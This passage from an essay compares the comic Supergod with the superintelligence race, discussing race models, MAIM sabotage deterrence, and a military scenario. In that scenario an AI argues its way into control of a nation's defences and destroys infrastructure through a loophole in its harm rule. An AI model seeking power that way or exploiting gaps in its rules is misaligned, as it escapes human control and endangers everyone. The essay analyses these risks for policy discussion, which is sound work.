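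Several of the others are also recognisably human in some ways. Craven is a damaged man who wants some peace. Dajjal's senses are beyond us, but the motive he gives is boredom. Lugus sneers at people for still needing gods.

Maitreya is the hardest to interpret. Nevett thinks his job, like Krishna's, is to save his country, and that the monster is a weapon he needs for that and makes in the most horrible way possible. No Flying No Tights says he makes it "for reasons beyond human understanding". Nevett's reading is tidy, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why a guardian of the Chinese people would sacrifice so many of them for one fight after going out of his way to spare a few prisoners.

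## How well the comic fits a race to build superintelligence

Few people have compared *Supergod* with the race to build superintelligence, and mostly in passing. Apart from the two reader comments on Boing Boing in 2012, the clearest case is on TV Tropes, where fans list Krishna under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot" and "Zeroth Law Rebellion". The second heading covers machines that interpret an order to protect people so broadly that it justifies harming them.

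Reactor's *Creating Gods Through Science and Magic* (2019), an essay by the science fiction critic James Davis Nicoll, discusses both people who become gods and "godlike computers", and warns against trusting programmers to build in ethical limits. Nicoll does not mention *Supergod*, but a reader did in the comments, describing it as a story that takes the theme to its logical extreme through an arms race. The reader called the beings superheroes and did not mention AI. Kapcár's study is more scholarly, but it is about fiction rather than arms policy.

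The analogy is therefore a reader's idea, which no strategist or AI researcher seems to have defended. Anyone who wants to test it has to start with arguments about the AI race itself.

### Why a team cuts safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of several teams competing to make the first powerful AI. It has five quantities:

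- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- µ is the importance of skill. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

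Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In an example with two teams, *e* and µ are both 1, neither team knows how capable anyone is, and both start with safety at 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005 from an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The team still benefits overall, and the other team can make the same calculation.

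The two teams go on cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain from cutting further equals the loss. There, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%. Although neither team has miscalculated, each can expect a result worth only 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

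| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was always lowest when teams knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. They also found that adding teams can instead reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

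*Supergod* has most of the conditions that make the figures in the table bad. At least six countries run programmes, and they are hostile to each other. If Reddin is right that "we" knew about the foreign laboratories, the countries also know a good deal about their rivals' work.

However, the comic lacks the tradeoff between safety and speed that the whole model depends on. Reddin's story contains no clear case of a team skipping a precaution to finish before a rival. Britain sent up its astronauts with too little shielding, but that was before the race began. India gave Krishna a terrible order, but nothing suggests that its scientists would have written a better one with more time. Ellis doesn't show the teams rushing, though a reader can easily assume they did, since governments in a race do hurry.

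The comic also has no finishing line. In the model, the first AI decides the outcome and the losers' projects do no harm. Ellis covers a danger that this leaves out, since the beings that lose to Krishna still kill enormous numbers of people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an argument against building superintelligence, lists four ways a race can end: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's capacity to go on, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. The comic comes closest to the fourth, followed by a good deal of the third.

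### Sabotage before the machine is finished

The states in the comic seem to leave each other's laboratories alone and attack the beings once they are awake. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect nearly the reverse. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplies data for training AI.) They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

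A saboteur might start with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count this kind of deterrence as racing, because it slows both sides down.

The timing of Pakistan's attack matters because it fires its missiles at a being who can turn them round in the air. A raid on the cloning laboratory a year earlier would have had to get past only Indian air defences. That raid might also have started an ordinary war between two nuclear powers, and MAIM carries the same risk. Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit the risk through better communication between rivals and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill civilians.

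A major objection is that governments may not be able to see what they are supposed to attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that the scheme depends on the United States and China watching each other's progress, and thinks both are likely to misjudge it. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

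In an essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. America might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. A government that expects an attack as soon as it looks close to success may decide to strike first, and its rival can anticipate this. Spying is also an awkward remedy, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the work.

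Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend MAIM by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. They may well be right about the impulse, but if states are going to attack regardless of approval, they will also make mistakes, so the case for MAIM depends on how much those measures improve what each side can see. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by other means, states could only threaten missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

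Even with excellent spies, rival states might have seen little reason to attack Krishna's laboratory, because India was building him to deal with its own problems. Even his makers did not see the danger in the order they gave him. MAIM is designed to deter a state that wants to dominate the others. It offers less protection against a state that means no harm but gives its AI the wrong instructions, unless rivals treat every sufficiently powerful project as a threat, whatever its purpose.

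### A military version of the same story

The closest parallel to *Supergod* in recent writing about strategy is a scenario in Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by Marine Corps University Press. In the scenario, OpenAI announces in late 2026 an AI more capable than the smartest people. China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering, and the American government takes control of OpenAI's system. The next few years bring great prosperity, with new cancer treatments and defences that make incoming missiles useless, while both sides prepare for war.

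The American AI then asks for control of all the country's defences, insisting that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart. It gets control on May 27, 2030. Within twelve hours the Chinese AI concludes that an attack is almost certain and responds, and the two destroy each other in a war that people cannot see. Almost all advanced technology stops working within hours. Humanity is left with seventeenth-century technology, and neither side knows who won.

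Much of Zweibelson's scenario could come from Ellis. Each nation has its own superhuman mind, a government lets one loose because it fears another, and the people it was supposed to protect lose everything in a fight they cannot follow. The scenario even includes a badly drafted order. American policy forbids any such AI to harm a human being, and Zweibelson writes that the AIs cannot harm people directly. Instead, they wreck everything people live on, because the rule doesn't cover it.

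Unlike most of the supergods, Zweibelson's AI argues for more power, and a functioning government gives it that power after years of good service. Krishna never has to persuade anyone. Lugus's release is a better match, though it depends on spores, while the American AI needs only a frightened leadership and a plausible case.

The two writers also want different things from the story. Zweibelson argues that the "Free World" must both win the race and avoid the dangers that await any winner. *Supergod* offers little encouragement for that, since being first or strongest saves nobody in it. The resemblance shows that a military academic can take the comic's basic situation seriously without mentioning the comic, but it doesn't confirm either version, because both men made up their wars.

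### Companies, copies and agreements

Governments build nearly all the supergods, but companies lead the race to build superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as a race between companies and "somewhat between countries". A government can stop its own companies by law, but no one in the comic has that kind of authority over the supergod programmes. Stopping a race between countries would take what *Keep the Future Human* calls "unprecedented international coordination".

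The difference may shrink. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. It warns that the mere possibility of very fast progress could set off an arms race between states, in which humanity might lose control of AI altogether. Zweibelson's scenario likewise begins with a company and ends with a national weapon. The comic is closer to the race these writers fear than to the current one.

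AI is also software, so its makers can copy it, run it many thousands of times before release, watch what it does, change it and try again. There is only one Krishna, and India finds out what he will do by switching him on. AI companies therefore have a real advantage over the Indian scientists, but testing has limits. A test can itself do damage if the model isn't fully contained, as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests showed. Tests also cover only the situations their designers thought of, and testing a model that has no power over a country can't show how it would use such power.

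Copying also creates dangers. A thief can take an AI model without depriving its owner of it, as China does in Zweibelson's scenario, and destroying one copy leaves the others running. Most of the supergods are single, irreplaceable beings. The exception is Lugus, a fungus whose spores spread it over the whole planet after the others have killed each other. In this respect, it resembles software more than the robots do.

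Governments in the comic never propose an agreement to cooperate, and their one diplomatic effort is to send a fungus to talk to Krishna. In the real world, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations on November 30, 2026 to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This is so far only a proposal, and the hard part will be getting the United States and China to accept checks on their own projects.

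The compact includes disclosure, which conflicts with the race model, where information raises the danger. Rivals can learn what an AI can do from a report that it did something alarming. But a government could report an accident without publishing how close it is to the next breakthrough. The table also gives some reason for optimism if trust improves, because with enmity at 0.5, teams that know about everyone are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

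Two competing companies have already handled a danger together on a smaller scale, when either might have tried to exploit it or boast about it alone. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the names of the algorithms and their methods for finding the weaknesses.

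It was a fairly easy case for cooperation. Both companies are American, both depend on a working internet, and neither had to give up its place in the race. A promise to stop training a more powerful model would require them to give up far more. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that rivals might make such a promise if they came to see the contest as a "suicide race", and points to the arms reductions that followed when the nuclear powers accepted that nobody could win a nuclear war. Ellis's governments have less time to learn, because they can't see what a war between supergods is like until they are in one.

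### Arguing from a story about gods

Someone might accept all these comparisons and still think it foolish to learn about AI from a comic. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more generally to people starting discussions of AI with films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, as if these were cases from history. A forecaster should consider many possible outcomes and how likely each is, but a storyteller has to pick one and does so because it makes a good story. Films also shape what people expect even when they know the story is invented.

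In *Supergod*, Dajjal blows himself up just as peace breaks out. The timing makes the final issue dramatic, but it isn't evidence of how often peace fails. The Cold War was a real arms race with weapons that could have ended civilization, and it ended without such a catastrophe.

A story can still suggest a way for things to go wrong, which people can then examine by other means. The two-team calculation doesn't depend on the comic, and neither does the objection that spies cannot see a breakthrough. Dajjal's boredom has no such independent support, and nobody should plan for it. This reasoning protects only careful readers from being misled, though. Someone who finishes the comic with a vivid picture of a shattered Moon may feel that catastrophe is more likely, without having learned any evidence that it is.

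A second complaint is that talk of godlike AI serves the people building it. O'Sullivan argues this in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. Executives who warn that their product might end the world present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to make it. The warnings attract investment and draw attention away from present harms, such as software that dictates warehouse workers' movements. On this view, comparing AI to Krishna gives AI companies free publicity. O'Sullivan thinks talk of an arms race with China also serves them, by making haste seem patriotic and restraint seem reckless.

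O'Sullivan has a point about the language, and part of his criticism applies to the comic. Reddin treats the making of gods as a compulsion, and if people cannot help building such things, there is no use asking whether they should. This closely resembles the talk of inevitability that O'Sullivan criticises in Silicon Valley. But Ellis does not flatter the makers. None of them becomes the trusted guardian of humanity, and Reddin's reverence helps to destroy humanity.

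O'Sullivan's argument also leaves open whether the warnings are true. A company may profit from saying that its product is dangerous and still be right. His remark that human-level AI has always seemed a couple of decades away is less convincing now that AI has advanced so far, but his question about who gains from the talk is still a good one. The race model at least lets people discuss the danger without invoking gods. Its teams would cut safety if finishing first mattered enough to them, even if they were drug companies or shipyards.
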